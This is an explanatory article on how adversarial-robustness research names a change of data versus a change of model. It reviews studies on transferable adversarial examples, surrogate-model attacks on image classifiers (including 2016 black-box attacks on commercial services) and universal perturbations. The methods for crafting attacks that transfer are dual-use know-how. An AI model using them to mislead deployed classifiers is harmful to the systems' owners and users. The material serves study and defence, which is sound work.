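# Transfer across models and generalisation across data: how robustness research names two kinds of change

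## The two changes: new data for the same model, and a new model for the same input

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. People who build or test one usually want to know how far a result will hold beyond the original case. They can test this by giving the same model new data, such as photographs from a camera that supplied none of its training images, or by giving the same input to a different model.

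Robustness research studies how models behave when conditions change or when somebody tampers with the inputs. It deals with both kinds of change, but its vocabulary does not distinguish them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard terminology of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "transfers" for moving an attack from one model to another. Two pages earlier, it describes certain perturbations that "generalize across deep network architectures", which is also a move from one model to another.

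### Models, data and loss

A model that labels photographs takes a grid of pixel values as its input x and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The model computes these probabilities from the input using a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts.

Training needs pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an output is. The usual loss for labelling tasks is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average loss over the training data. Developers keep other examples back as test data, because a model can do well on its training examples just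 by fitting their peculiarities.

Statisticians describe the source of the examples as a distribution P, which sets how often each pair of input and label occurs. Ordinary test data come from the same P as the training data, while photographs from another camera come from a different distribution Q.

Write L(f, x, y) for the loss of model f on input x with true label y. The average loss of f under P is then

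R(f, P) = E[L(f, x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where E stands for the average over all such draws. A change of data keeps f and compares R(f, P) with R(f, Q). (The literature has separate names for the ways in which P and Q can differ.) A change of model keeps x and y and compares L(f, x, y) with L(g, x, y), where g is the other model.

Surveys often use a shorter notation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes the loss as L(x, y), leaving out the model. This is harmless when there is only one model, but the notation cannot show a change of model.

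The letter f stands for the trained function, including its parameters. Two networks with the same architecture (the same layout of layers) are therefore different models if their developers trained them on different images. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, treat transfer between such networks as the easiest of three levels of transfer between models. Transfer to another architecture trained for the same task is harder, and transfer to a network that does another task is harder still. Because new training data produce a new model, a change of data here means only a change in the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

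### Adversarial examples and the models they pass between

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Wiyatno and colleagues add that it should still look like a valid input to a human. The perturbation is the alteration itself, r = x′ − x, where x is the original input and x′ is the altered one.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises L(f, x′, y) while no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. Its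 iterative version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a benchmark on 1,000 images, with ε set to 16 of the 255 brightness levels and ten steps for the untargeted iterative attacks.

This requires access to the model's parameters. An attacker without it can use another model, the surrogate, to make the altered image and then submit that image to the target model. Adversarial transferability is the property that an adversarial example made on one model also misleads another.

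Authors use different names for the two models. Wang and colleagues call the target model the "victim model", while Vassilev and colleagues call the surrogate a "substitute". *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "source" as a synonym for surrogate, an unfortunate choice because specialists in domain adaptation use "source" and "target" for two distributions of data. The attacker in *Defense That Attacks* sends the target model no queries while making the examples, but Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who train the substitute on the target model's answers. Such a surrogate partly imitates its target, so a successful attack is weaker evidence that independently trained models share a weakness.

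### One grid for both changes

Both changes can be shown in one grid, with a row for each model and a column for each set of inputs. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar grid, but with single inputs as rows and models as columns. Each cell below gives how many of 100 images the model labels correctly. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary test images | Images from another camera | Images chosen for the attack, unaltered | The same images, altered on A |
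|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 71 | 100 | 5 |
| Model B | not measured | not measured | not measured | 60 |

Model A correctly labels 92 of 100 ordinary test images and 71 of 100 images from another camera. This comparison lies along a row because the model stays the same while the images change. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(A, P) is about 0.08 and R(A, Q) is about 0.29.

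The attacker then picks 100 images that A labels correctly and uses A's gradients to alter them. Of these, 95 mislead A and 40 mislead B. This comparison runs down a column, since the images stay the same and the model changes. The gap in published results can be wider than in this invented example. Wang and colleagues report that images altered by the iterative method on ResNet-50, a standard network, misled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and another network, VGG-16, 36.5% of the time.

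An attack on A alone stays in A's row. A's correct labels fall from 100 to 5 because the input changes while the model stays the same. Transferability becomes relevant only when someone tests the altered images on B.

Unlike the comparison between models, the comparison of A's 92 and 71 uses two different sets of photographs, so only the averages can be compared. With 100 images in each set, the gap of 21 points has a standard error of about 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The camera may still not be the cause, because whoever took the second set may have photographed harder subjects. An experimenter could settle that by photographing the same objects with both cameras.

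The images are the same down the column, so the two models can be compared on each one. Only five altered images failed to mislead A, so at least 35 of the 40 that misled B also misled A. Strictly, an altered image that A still labels correctly is not an adversarial example for A. If the transfer rate counts only the 95 images that misled A, it lies between 35 and 40 out of 95, or 37% to 42%. Wang and colleagues define the success rate more simply, as the share of all the adversarial examples that the victim model labels wrongly.

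A more serious gap in the grid is that B was never tested on the unaltered images, which the attacker chose because A got them right. If B would have mislabelled 12 of them anyway, the alteration may account for as few as 28 of B's 40 errors. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by usually using 500 samples that every surrogate and target system handled correctly before the attack. However, images that several models all get right are likely to be easier than average, and each added model makes the selection stricter, so the resulting rate describes those images rather than images in general.

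### What is carried over, and what is replaced

Most claims of this kind, whichever verb they use, can be sorted by what the experimenter carries over and what they replace. They may carry over a model, an input, a perturbation, or a model's learned features, and they may replace the data, the model, or the task.

Testing A on data from the second camera keeps the model and changes the data, while giving the altered images to B keeps the finished inputs and changes the model. In universality, the attacker keeps the perturbation r and adds it to new images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single perturbations that mislead a network on most images, including images not used to compute them. The test therefore concerns L(f, x + r, y) for one fixed r and many new x.

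Transfer learning reuses what a model learned on one task for another. Vassilev and colleagues describe the common two-stage form. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled data. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on data for a specific task. The learned features carry over, at least in part, but fine-tuning changes the parameters and so produces a new model. The new model may also have new labels. If it does, it does not belong on the old grid, because each cell counts correct labels, and which labels are correct depends on the task.

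| Term | Carried over | Replaced | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The trained model | The data | Along a row |
| Adversarial transferability | The altered input | The model | Down a column |
| Universality | The perturbation | The input to which it is added | Along a row |
| Transfer learning | Learned features | The task, usually with its data | A new model, often on a new grid |

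*Universal adversarial perturbations* also tests perturbations on architectures other than the one that produced them, under the name "cross-model universality". It calls the perturbations "doubly-universal" because they work to some extent across images and across networks. "Doubly" is accurate because the experimenter has replaced both the image and the network, and needs evidence for each change.

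### What each result licenses

A's 71 correct labels on images from another camera are evidence of how A performs on images like those. B's empty cell in that column could still hold any number from 0 to 100. A's result also doesn't show whether images altered using A would mislead B, because the test involved only A.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose a company wants to replace A with B, and knows that B labels 60 of the altered images correctly while A labels only 5 correctly. The company then knows that B resists many images made against A, but not how B handles the other camera. Nor does it know how well B withstands attack in general, because an attacker with access to B's parameters would make a new set of altered images against B. That set would be a new column, and B might do as badly on it as A did on the images made against A.

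These are points of logic, and in practice models are less independent than the logic alone would suggest. Kaplun and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which standard image models agreed with one another far more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. They also reproduce the known finding that, across a wide variety of models, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is a good predictor of accuracy on a newer version of the test set. Somebody who knows such a regularity can make a reasonable guess at an empty cell, but the guess then rests on the regularity as well as on the figure in the neighbouring cell.

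Kaplun and colleagues looked for cases where such regularities break. They took one input at a time and measured how often models of increasing overall accuracy classified it correctly, rather than averaging one model's results over many inputs. More accurate models did better on many images but worse on others. In one photograph of a Dalmatian with a football, only the more accurate models detected the ball, which made them less likely to choose the label "Dalmatian". The researchers assembled a test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, of 1,000 labelled images on which better models did worse. For standard models trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images, a 20% improvement on the ordinary test data was accompanied by a drop of nearly 20% on CIFAR-10-Neg.

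They picked those pictures for this behaviour, so the result does not show how often such a large reversal occurs in images not selected for it. It does show that a ranking of models on one set of inputs can reverse on another, even when the labels are correct. Anyone who wants to infer B's row from A's therefore has to measure how closely A and B agree on the kind of image the inference is about.

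## Transferability: the same adversarial input given to a different model

The team that coined the term "adversarial example" used the word "generalisation" to describe an example made to fool one model also fooling another. "Transferability" became the usual word over the next few years. Researchers also changed how they measured it, so two papers that report a "transfer rate" may have counted different things.

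### "Cross model" and "cross training-set" generalisation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. In symbols, they wanted to

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the perturbation r, l is the chosen label, and no pixel may leave the permitted range of brightness. Neural networks make the exact problem too hard to solve. The team therefore minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the network's loss for the label l, and adjusted the weight until the network gave that label.

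They found such a perturbation for every image they tried. They then gave the altered images to other networks and described two further properties. "Cross model generalization" meant that networks trained from scratch with different hyperparameters also mislabelled many of the images. (Hyperparameters are choices a developer makes before training, such as the number of layers.) "Cross training-set generalization" meant that networks trained from scratch on entirely different examples also mislabelled many of them.

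For the first property they used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. They trained six models, from simple linear classifiers to networks with two hidden layers. For each model, they altered the training images until the model misclassified all of them, then tested the other five on the altered images. The error rates of these other models ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

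Some of these errors were not caused by the attack. One linear classifier, deliberately trained with a very strong penalty on large weights, mislabelled 21.2% of its unaltered training images. Its error rate was 21.1% on the images altered to mislead one of the two-layer networks, so this result is not evidence of transfer. The evidence for transfer in the opposite direction is much stronger. The two-layer network made no errors on its unaltered training images, but it mislabelled 48.1% of the images altered to mislead the linear classifier. These perturbations were more than twice as large as those needed to mislead the network directly, which probably increased the error rate.

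### The experiment with two halves of MNIST

To study the second property, Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks. Two had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, but were trained on different halves. The third had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units and was trained on the first half. This time the team altered test images, which none of the networks had been trained on.

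Each row below stands for one set of altered images, and each column for a network that received them. The figures are error rates.

| Images altered on | 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 123-456, first half | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100-100, second half | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| No network (random noise of similar size) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

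Images altered to mislead the first network misled the different architecture trained on the same half of the data 26.2% of the time, but misled the same architecture trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. The networks got about 2% of the unaltered test images wrong, and random noise produced error rates of 2% to 3%, so the 5.9% is only about three and a half points above the background error rate.

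Only the 26.2% rate in this table supports the conclusion that two models share more weaknesses when they share training data than when they share an architecture. When the surrogate and target model swap places, the rate falls to 6.25%, which is no higher than the rates between networks trained on different halves.

A second test supports the conclusion more strongly. The team kept the direction of each perturbation but lengthened it, so that the typical change per pixel rose from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Images from the first network now misled the different architecture 98% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 96%. The rates between networks trained on different halves were much lower, from 22% to 50%. For the two networks with the same architecture, the rate was 43% in one direction and 27% in the other. Noise of the same size still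 produced error rates below 3%, so the size of the change alone cannot explain these results.

The jump from 26.2% to 98% also shows how much a transfer rate depends on how far the attacker perturbs the image. The smallest perturbation that misleads the surrogate model moves the image barely past the point where the surrogate's label changes. If the target model's label changes slightly further on, the image doesn't mislead the target. A larger perturbation in the same direction can mislead both models.

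The design does not control for chance differences between training runs. Networks with identical architecture and data can still differ because of their random starting weights. A fourth network, with the same architecture and the same half of the data as the first but new starting weights, would have shown how much of the drop to 5.9% came from the new training images.

### Why "cross training-set" is a change of model

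The experiment on "cross training-set generalization" tried the same altered test images on different networks. The team had trained one 100-100 network on the first half of the training data and another on the second half. The phrase suggests that a model was given new data, but the data changed earlier, when the team trained the second network.

Szegedy and colleagues also report how the same networks performed on different data. The network f₁ made no errors on the half of the training images it had learned from and mislabelled 2.4% of the other half. This is generalisation in the ordinary sense, and the team also uses the word this way when asking how a network with "high generalization performance" can fail on images that look like ordinary ones.

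The 2.4% and the 5.9% both come from the division of MNIST into halves. The 2.4% is f₁'s error rate on ordinary images that it did not learn from, and the 5.9% is the rate at which images altered using f₁ mislead f₂. A developer wants both rates to be low, but "good generalisation" would mean a low error rate on the ordinary images and a high one on the altered images.

### One verb for two changes

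*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) still uses the earlier word, "generalization". Its abstract mentions the "generalization across architectures and training sets" of adversarial examples, and one section is titled "Why do adversarial examples generalize?"

They also used the word "transferable" when reporting an experiment with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Examples made on an ordinary network misled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network misled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 17.9% of the examples made on itself, slightly less than its 19.6% error rate on those made on the ordinary network. This can happen because the fast gradient sign method does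 not always find the most damaging perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues use "generalize" ambiguously in their closing summary. They refer to "the generalization of adversarial examples across different models", and two points later they write that "adversarial perturbations generalize across different clean examples". The first statement describes a change of model, and the second describes what later authors called universality. Both effects may have the same cause, since the paper attributes both to the direction of the perturbation, but a researcher still has to test them separately, with new models for one and new images for the other.

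### "Transferability" gets a formula

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used the newer word in the title of *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They called the property "adversarial sample transferability" ("adversarial sample" is their name for an adversarial example) and noted that it can hold even between models with very different architectures. A footnote distinguishes transferability from "knowledge transfer", the reuse of what a model has learned.

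Their formula, with the notation slightly rearranged, is

Ω(f, f′) = |{x in X : f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δₓ)}|.

Here f is the surrogate model, f′ is the target model, X is a set of ordinary inputs, and δₓ is the perturbation that the attacker made for input x using f. The vertical bars mean the number of elements in the set, so Ω is a count, although the text calls it a "rate". Dividing Ω by the number of inputs gives the rate. With the team's 10,000 test images, a count of 4,900 would be a rate of 49%.

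Papernot and colleagues divided transferability into two kinds. Intra-technique transferability holds between models built with the same machine-learning technique but with different starting parameters or training data. Cross-technique transferability holds between models built with different techniques, such as a neural network and a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests.

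The intra-technique experiment used five models per technique, each trained on a separate set of 10,000 MNIST images. More than 94% of the altered images transferred between models that used logistic regression, a simple linear method, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted transfer better.

The cross-technique experiment used one model per technique, each trained on the same 50,000 images. A support vector machine mislabelled 91.43% of the images altered to mislead a logistic regression model, and a decision tree mislabelled 87.42% of them. The neural network was the hardest to mislead, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%.

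The two sets of rates are not directly comparable. In the intra-technique experiment, the team adjusted the attacks until almost every altered image misled its surrogate. In the cross-technique experiment, they tried to make the perturbations equally large, and succeeded for every technique except decision trees, whose perturbations were much smaller. The range for the neural network includes images altered using the network itself as the surrogate, so even those misled it at most 38.27% of the time.

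The paper's best-known results come from attacks on digit classifiers that the team trained on Amazon's and Google's commercial services without knowing how the services worked. Using logistic regression surrogates trained with 800 queries to each classifier, the team made images that the Amazon model mislabelled 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94% of the time. The Amazon model had labelled 92.17% of ordinary test images correctly, so its usual error rate explains little of this. While analysing the results, the team found that Amazon's service also used logistic regression. The 96.19% is therefore a rate of transfer between two models that use the same technique, and a neural network surrogate trained with the same number of queries reached 87.44%. These results are from 2016 and involve an easy task, so they are weak evidence about the services either company sells today.

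### Changed labels and wrong labels

Ω counts the inputs on which the target model's label changes, regardless of the true label. Most later work uses the true label. For example, the attack success rate (ASR) in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every altered image for which f′(x′) ≠ y.

The two measures disagree whenever the target model made a mistake before the attack. Suppose an image shows a 3.

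| Target model's label before | Label after | Changed label (Ω) | Wrong label (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | counted | counted |
| 5 | 5 | not counted | counted |
| 5 | 3 | counted | not counted |
| 5 | 8 | counted | counted |

In the second row the attack achieved nothing, but the image still raises the success rate. In the third row the perturbation corrected the target model's mistake, yet this counts as a transfer under Ω. Neither problem arises if the experimenter first removes every image that the target model gets wrong, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* usually does.

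The size of the problem depends on the target model. Wang and colleagues tested many attack methods on the same set of models, including an adversarially trained network. VGG-16's error rate rose from 36.5% under the plain iterative method to 95.3% under MEF, the best of the methods that change how the attacker uses gradients, but the adversarially trained network's rose only from 39.7% to 47.6%. Since a much better attack made so little difference, a large part of the 39.7% is probably images the network would have got wrong without any attack. The restrained linear classifier of 2013 had the same problem.

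### Whether the surrogate model has to be misled

The target model can misclassify an image altered using a surrogate even when the surrogate classifies it correctly. Whether this counts as transfer depends on the definition. Papernot and colleagues define δₓ as the smallest perturbation that changes the label the surrogate assigns, so in theory the surrogate's answer always changes. In practice, they used approximate methods that sometimes fail, and Ω is computed without checking whether the surrogate's answer changed. Their verbal definition doesn't require the surrogate to be wrong either, since it covers samples "produced to be misclassified" by the surrogate whether or not the attempt worked. Wang and colleagues also calculate their success rate without this check.

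In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses two methods to alter 1,000 images that the surrogate and the target model both label correctly.

| | Single-step method | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images that mislead the surrogate | 400 | 1,000 |
| Of these, images that also mislead the target model | 240 | 360 |
| Images that mislead only the target model | 60 | 0 |
| Raw rate: all errors of the target model out of 1,000 | 30% | 36% |
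| Conditional rate: shared errors out of the surrogate's errors | 60% | 36% |

The iterative method has a higher raw rate but a lower conditional rate than the single-step method. An attacker who must submit every image would prefer the iterative method, since it misleads the target model 360 times rather than 300. An attacker who can choose which images to submit would test the single-step images on the surrogate first, submit only the 400 that worked there, and succeed with 60% of them.

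The single-step column is more informative about whether two models share weaknesses. Of the 400 images that misled the surrogate, 60% also misled the target model, compared with 10% of the other 600. The iterative column allows no such comparison because every image misled the surrogate. The gap between 60% and 10% is still imperfect evidence, since some images may be easy to make adversarial for any model.

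The real benchmark contains a similar pair of methods. Wang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples on ResNet-50, the surrogate. These misled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, the target, 54.6% of the time. Because the two figures add up to 103.8%, at least 3.8% of the images must have misled both networks, and at most 49.2% can have. The two percentages therefore don't determine the conditional rate, which could be anything from about 8% to 100%. For the iterative method, which misled ResNet-50 almost every time, the same calculation gives a conditional rate between 36% and 37%.

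A raw transfer rate is almost as good as a conditional one when the attack nearly always misleads the surrogate. If the attack often fails on the surrogate, a paper needs to report how many images misled both models.

The benchmark's averages also need care, because they include the result on ResNet-50 when that network served as the surrogate. The single-step method averages 30.3% and the iterative method 27.7%, a gap of 2.6 points. Over the other twelve models and defences, the averages are about 28.7% and 21.7%, a gap of about 7 points. Including ResNet-50 narrows the gap because the iterative method has a near-perfect score on its own surrogate.

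### The method matters as much as the pair of models

The benchmark shows that transferability between two models varies with the attack method. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred methods, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and keeping the size limit and the images the same for each.

Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised the iterative method's success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. OPS, which gathers gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input, reached 98.8%. The gap between the iterative method and OPS was wider on ViT, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and has a very different architecture from ResNet-50. The iterative method misled ViT 7.5% of the time and OPS 90.6%.

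A low transfer rate therefore does not show that two models have different weaknesses, since the attacker may have used a method that transfers poorly. A developer who tests a new model only with images made by the iterative method could easily think the model is much safer than it is.

Wang and colleagues explain the iterative method's weakness as "overfitting on the surrogate model" and describe some improvements as better "generalization across architectures". Both phrases apply the vocabulary of training to an image instead of a network. The 2013 usage therefore persists in a February 2026 survey that has "transferability" in its title.

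They also point to practical details that can distort a comparison. Some researchers keep their altered images as exact decimal numbers, but an attacker usually has to send an ordinary image file, which rounds each pixel. The model's parameters matter too. A widely used software library now supplies newer and more robust versions of the ResNet networks, so two papers can name the same architecture but test different models.

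### Targeted and untargeted transfer

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a set of altered photographs, all of which the network AlexNet labelled "ostrich". (The word "targeted" refers to the chosen label. Both kinds of attack can have a target model.)

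In a transfer experiment, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks applies to each model separately. An attacker may alter a picture of a bus until the surrogate labels it "ostrich". If the target model then labels it "lorry", the attack has transferred as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one. The 2013 transfer tables count any wrong label, even though the method used to make the adversarial inputs aims at a chosen one.

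Goodfellow and colleagues measured something between the two. They made adversarial examples on a deep network without choosing the wrong label, then checked how often other models gave the same wrong label as the deep network. A simple linear classifier did so on 54.6% of the examples that the deep network misclassified, and on 84.6% of those that both models misclassified. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the linear classifier also misclassified about 65% of the examples that the deep network got wrong. For an RBF network, which gives high-confidence predictions only near particular points it has learned, the figures were 16.0% and 54.3%, and the same division gives about 29%.

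The separate figures are useful because a low rate of agreement can have two causes. The RBF network seldom gave the same wrong label as the deep network, mainly because it made fewer errors on these images and partly because it made different ones.

Despite agreement of this kind, targeted attacks have proved much harder to transfer than untargeted ones between modern image networks. Wang and colleagues tested BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, on VGG-16. It misled the network 96.8% of the time in the untargeted test but produced the chosen label only 27.2% of the time in the targeted one, even though they allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones. L2T, which learns how to combine several such transformations, did much better on the targeted test, with 80.5%, and scored 95.1% on the untargeted one. SU, a method designed for targeted attacks, reached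 100% on ResNet-50 but only 6.2% on VGG-16.

The benchmark's printed formula for the success rate covers only untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the formula must instead count images with f′(x′) = t, where t is the chosen label. This count includes few ordinary mistakes, because a network that mislabels an image will rarely give the attacker's label by accident. A successful targeted transfer is therefore stronger evidence that two models respond to the same features of an image. The adversarially trained network had an untargeted error rate of about 40%, but it gave the chosen label at most 0.2% of the time under eight of the nine methods that transform the input. Under the ninth, OPS, the rate was 45.2%.

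### How authors grade the distance between models

A target model can differ from the surrogate in its starting weights, architecture, technique, training data or task. Papers group these differences in various ways, and the table lists the terms used by Szegedy and colleagues (2013), Papernot and colleagues (2016) and Wang and colleagues (2026).

| How the target model differs | 2013 | 2016 | 2026 |
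|---|---|---|---|
| Another network architecture, same training images | Cross model | Intra-technique | Cross-model |
| Other training images from the same collection | Cross training-set | Intra-technique | Cross-model |
| Logistic regression instead of a neural network | Cross model | Cross-technique | Cross-model |
| Training data from another distribution | No term | Intra-technique, if the technique is the same | Cross-dataset |
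| Another task | No term | Outside the definition | Cross-domain |

Among the 2026 terms, "cross-dataset" applies when the two models learned from different distributions of data. Two halves of one collection normally have the same distribution, so the experiment that gave rise to "cross training-set generalization" would count as cross-model today. Like the older term, "cross-dataset" refers to a difference in training, and the test still gives the same altered input to both models. "Cross-domain" is looser, because Wang and colleagues use it for changes of task and subject matter together.

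Some authors also rank the differences by difficulty. Yuan and colleagues rank new training data as a smaller obstacle than a new architecture. The lengthened perturbations of 2013, however, transferred far more often to another architecture trained on the same images than to the same architecture trained on other images. That result came from three small networks on one easy task, so it does not establish the opposite ranking, but it shows that no single order can be assumed for every case. Experimenters therefore have to say how far apart the architectures and the training sets were.

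### Transferability in the NIST taxonomy

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which sets out standard terminology, has a section called "Transferability of Attacks", but it explains the term only by describing how an attacker uses a substitute model. The section gives no formula and no rule for counting successes, and the glossary has no entry for "transferability" or "surrogate model".

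In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained the substitute using only the target model's labels. The description is wrong to say they used "score-based" queries, which return the model's confidence in each label. The difference affects how much access the attack requires, since a service can hide its confidence scores but has to give its users an answer.

The section also uses "transferability" more broadly than most of the literature on adversarial examples, applying it to poisoning attacks, where the attacker tampers with training data. The attacker carries over corrupted training examples, and the target model learns from them instead of receiving them as inputs.

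The last technique in the section is expectation over transformation, which makes adversarial examples that still work when photographed from another angle. The attacker optimises the example over many simulated views so that it misleads the model in most of them. Vassilev and colleagues place the technique under transferability, although the model can stay the same and only the image that reaches it changes.

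## Universality: the same perturbation added to new inputs

An attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and three colleagues used "universal" for a single perturbation that works on most images, then extended "universality" to perturbations that also work on other networks. Later authors have used "transferability" for success on new images as well as on other networks. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "universality" for features that recur across models.

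### What makes a perturbation universal

Write f(x) for the label that model f gives to image x. A perturbation r is universal for f if it meets two conditions:

‖r‖ ≤ ξ

Pr[f(x + r) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from P.

Here P is a distribution of images, Pr stands for probability, ξ is the largest size allowed for the perturbation r, and δ is the share of images on which r may fail. If δ is 0.25, r must change the label of at least three-quarters of the images.

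The team measured size in two ways. The ℓ2 norm is the length of the whole perturbation, treated as a vector, which they limited to 2,000. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which they limited to 10. The images have average norms of about 50,000 (ℓ2) and 250 (ℓ∞), so each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm. The team called such perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, add that people can often just make out a distortion of this size.

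Whether a perturbation counts as universal depends on ξ and δ. One that changes 77.8% of labels is universal for δ = 0.25 but not for δ = 0.2. Akhtar and colleagues therefore consider "(δ, η)-universal" more exact, with η as their symbol for the size limit. They also changed the meaning of δ by requiring the probability to be at least δ instead of 1 − δ, so a small δ, which is a strict requirement in the 2016 definition, is a lenient one in theirs.

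The fooling rate is the measured share of images whose predicted label changes, so it ignores the true label, as does Papernot and colleagues' count Ω. Akhtar and Mian (2018) define it the same way in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. By 2021, Akhtar and colleagues had redefined it as the percentage of adversarial images that the model misclassifies. The fooling rates below all count changed labels.

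### A perturbation has its own training and test data

The algorithm starts with a perturbation r of zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If r does not already change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change it and adds this to r. Whenever r exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. This correction can undo some earlier successes, so the algorithm may need several passes through the images. It stops when the fooling rate on the set reaches the required level.

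The algorithm keeps the network's parameters fixed but fits r to the images much as a training algorithm fits parameters to examples. A high fooling rate on those images could therefore just reflect their peculiarities. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted each perturbation on 10,000 images from ImageNet's training set, about ten for each of its 1,000 classes, and then measured its fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used for fitting.

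The perturbations worked almost as well on the new images. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the fooling rate for VGG-19 was 77.8% on both sets. The largest drop among the six networks was for GoogLeNet, from 80.8% to 78.9%. With this many images, this 1.9-point drop is too large to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the fooling rate. Under the ℓ2 limit, the largest drop was 2.4 points.

The number of fitting images mattered much more. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation fitted on 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of just over 30% of the validation images. The rate was about 50% with 2,000 images, according to Akhtar and colleagues, and 78.9% with 10,000. Developers see the same pattern when they train a network on more examples.

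This is generalisation in the ordinary sense, except that a perturbation generalises instead of a model. The networks had probably also learned from the set that the fitting images came from, so the validation images were new to both the network and the perturbation. A large drop would have been hard to attribute to one or the other, but the drops were so small that this hardly matters here.

Both sets of images came from the same collection. The team also showed four photographs taken with a mobile phone, but four are too few to estimate a useful rate for images from other sources.

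### Why one perturbation can work on so many images

On the CaffeNet network, random perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed the labels of only 10% of the validation images, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%.

They explained the difference by the shape of the network's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. For most ImageNet images, a random perturbation needs a norm of about 20,000 to reach the boundary. If the parts of the boundary near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need to be about that large. A norm of 2,000 was enough, so the directions must be related.

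To test this, the team computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many validation images. Each one points straight at the nearest part of the boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. The team then took a random perturbation of norm 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. It changed nearly 38% of the labels. Knowing the subspace therefore helps a great deal, and choosing the best direction within it helps further.

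All of this concerns a single network. It explains why a perturbation fitted on some images works on others, but it predicts success on another network only if that network's boundary has similar directions. Vassilev and colleagues take the success of these perturbations across architectures as a sign that models trained for the same task have similar boundaries. That is a reasonable inference from the transfer results, but the subspace experiment does not test it because it did not compare the subspaces of different networks.

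### The same perturbation on other networks

The team published the results on other networks in a separate table. They don't specify there which images they used, but the figures for each perturbation on the network it was made for exactly match the earlier validation figures, so they almost certainly used the validation set. The two tables can therefore be read together. The figures below are fooling rates under the ℓ∞ limit.

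| Network used for fitting | Same network, fitting images | Same network, new images | Five other networks, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

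The VGG-19 perturbation lost nothing on new images. When the network also changed, the loss ranged from 4 points on the closely related VGG-16 to 24 points on GoogLeNet. The GoogLeNet perturbation lost 2 points on new images and another 33 to 40 when the network also changed. For every perturbation in the table, changing the network caused a larger drop than changing the images.

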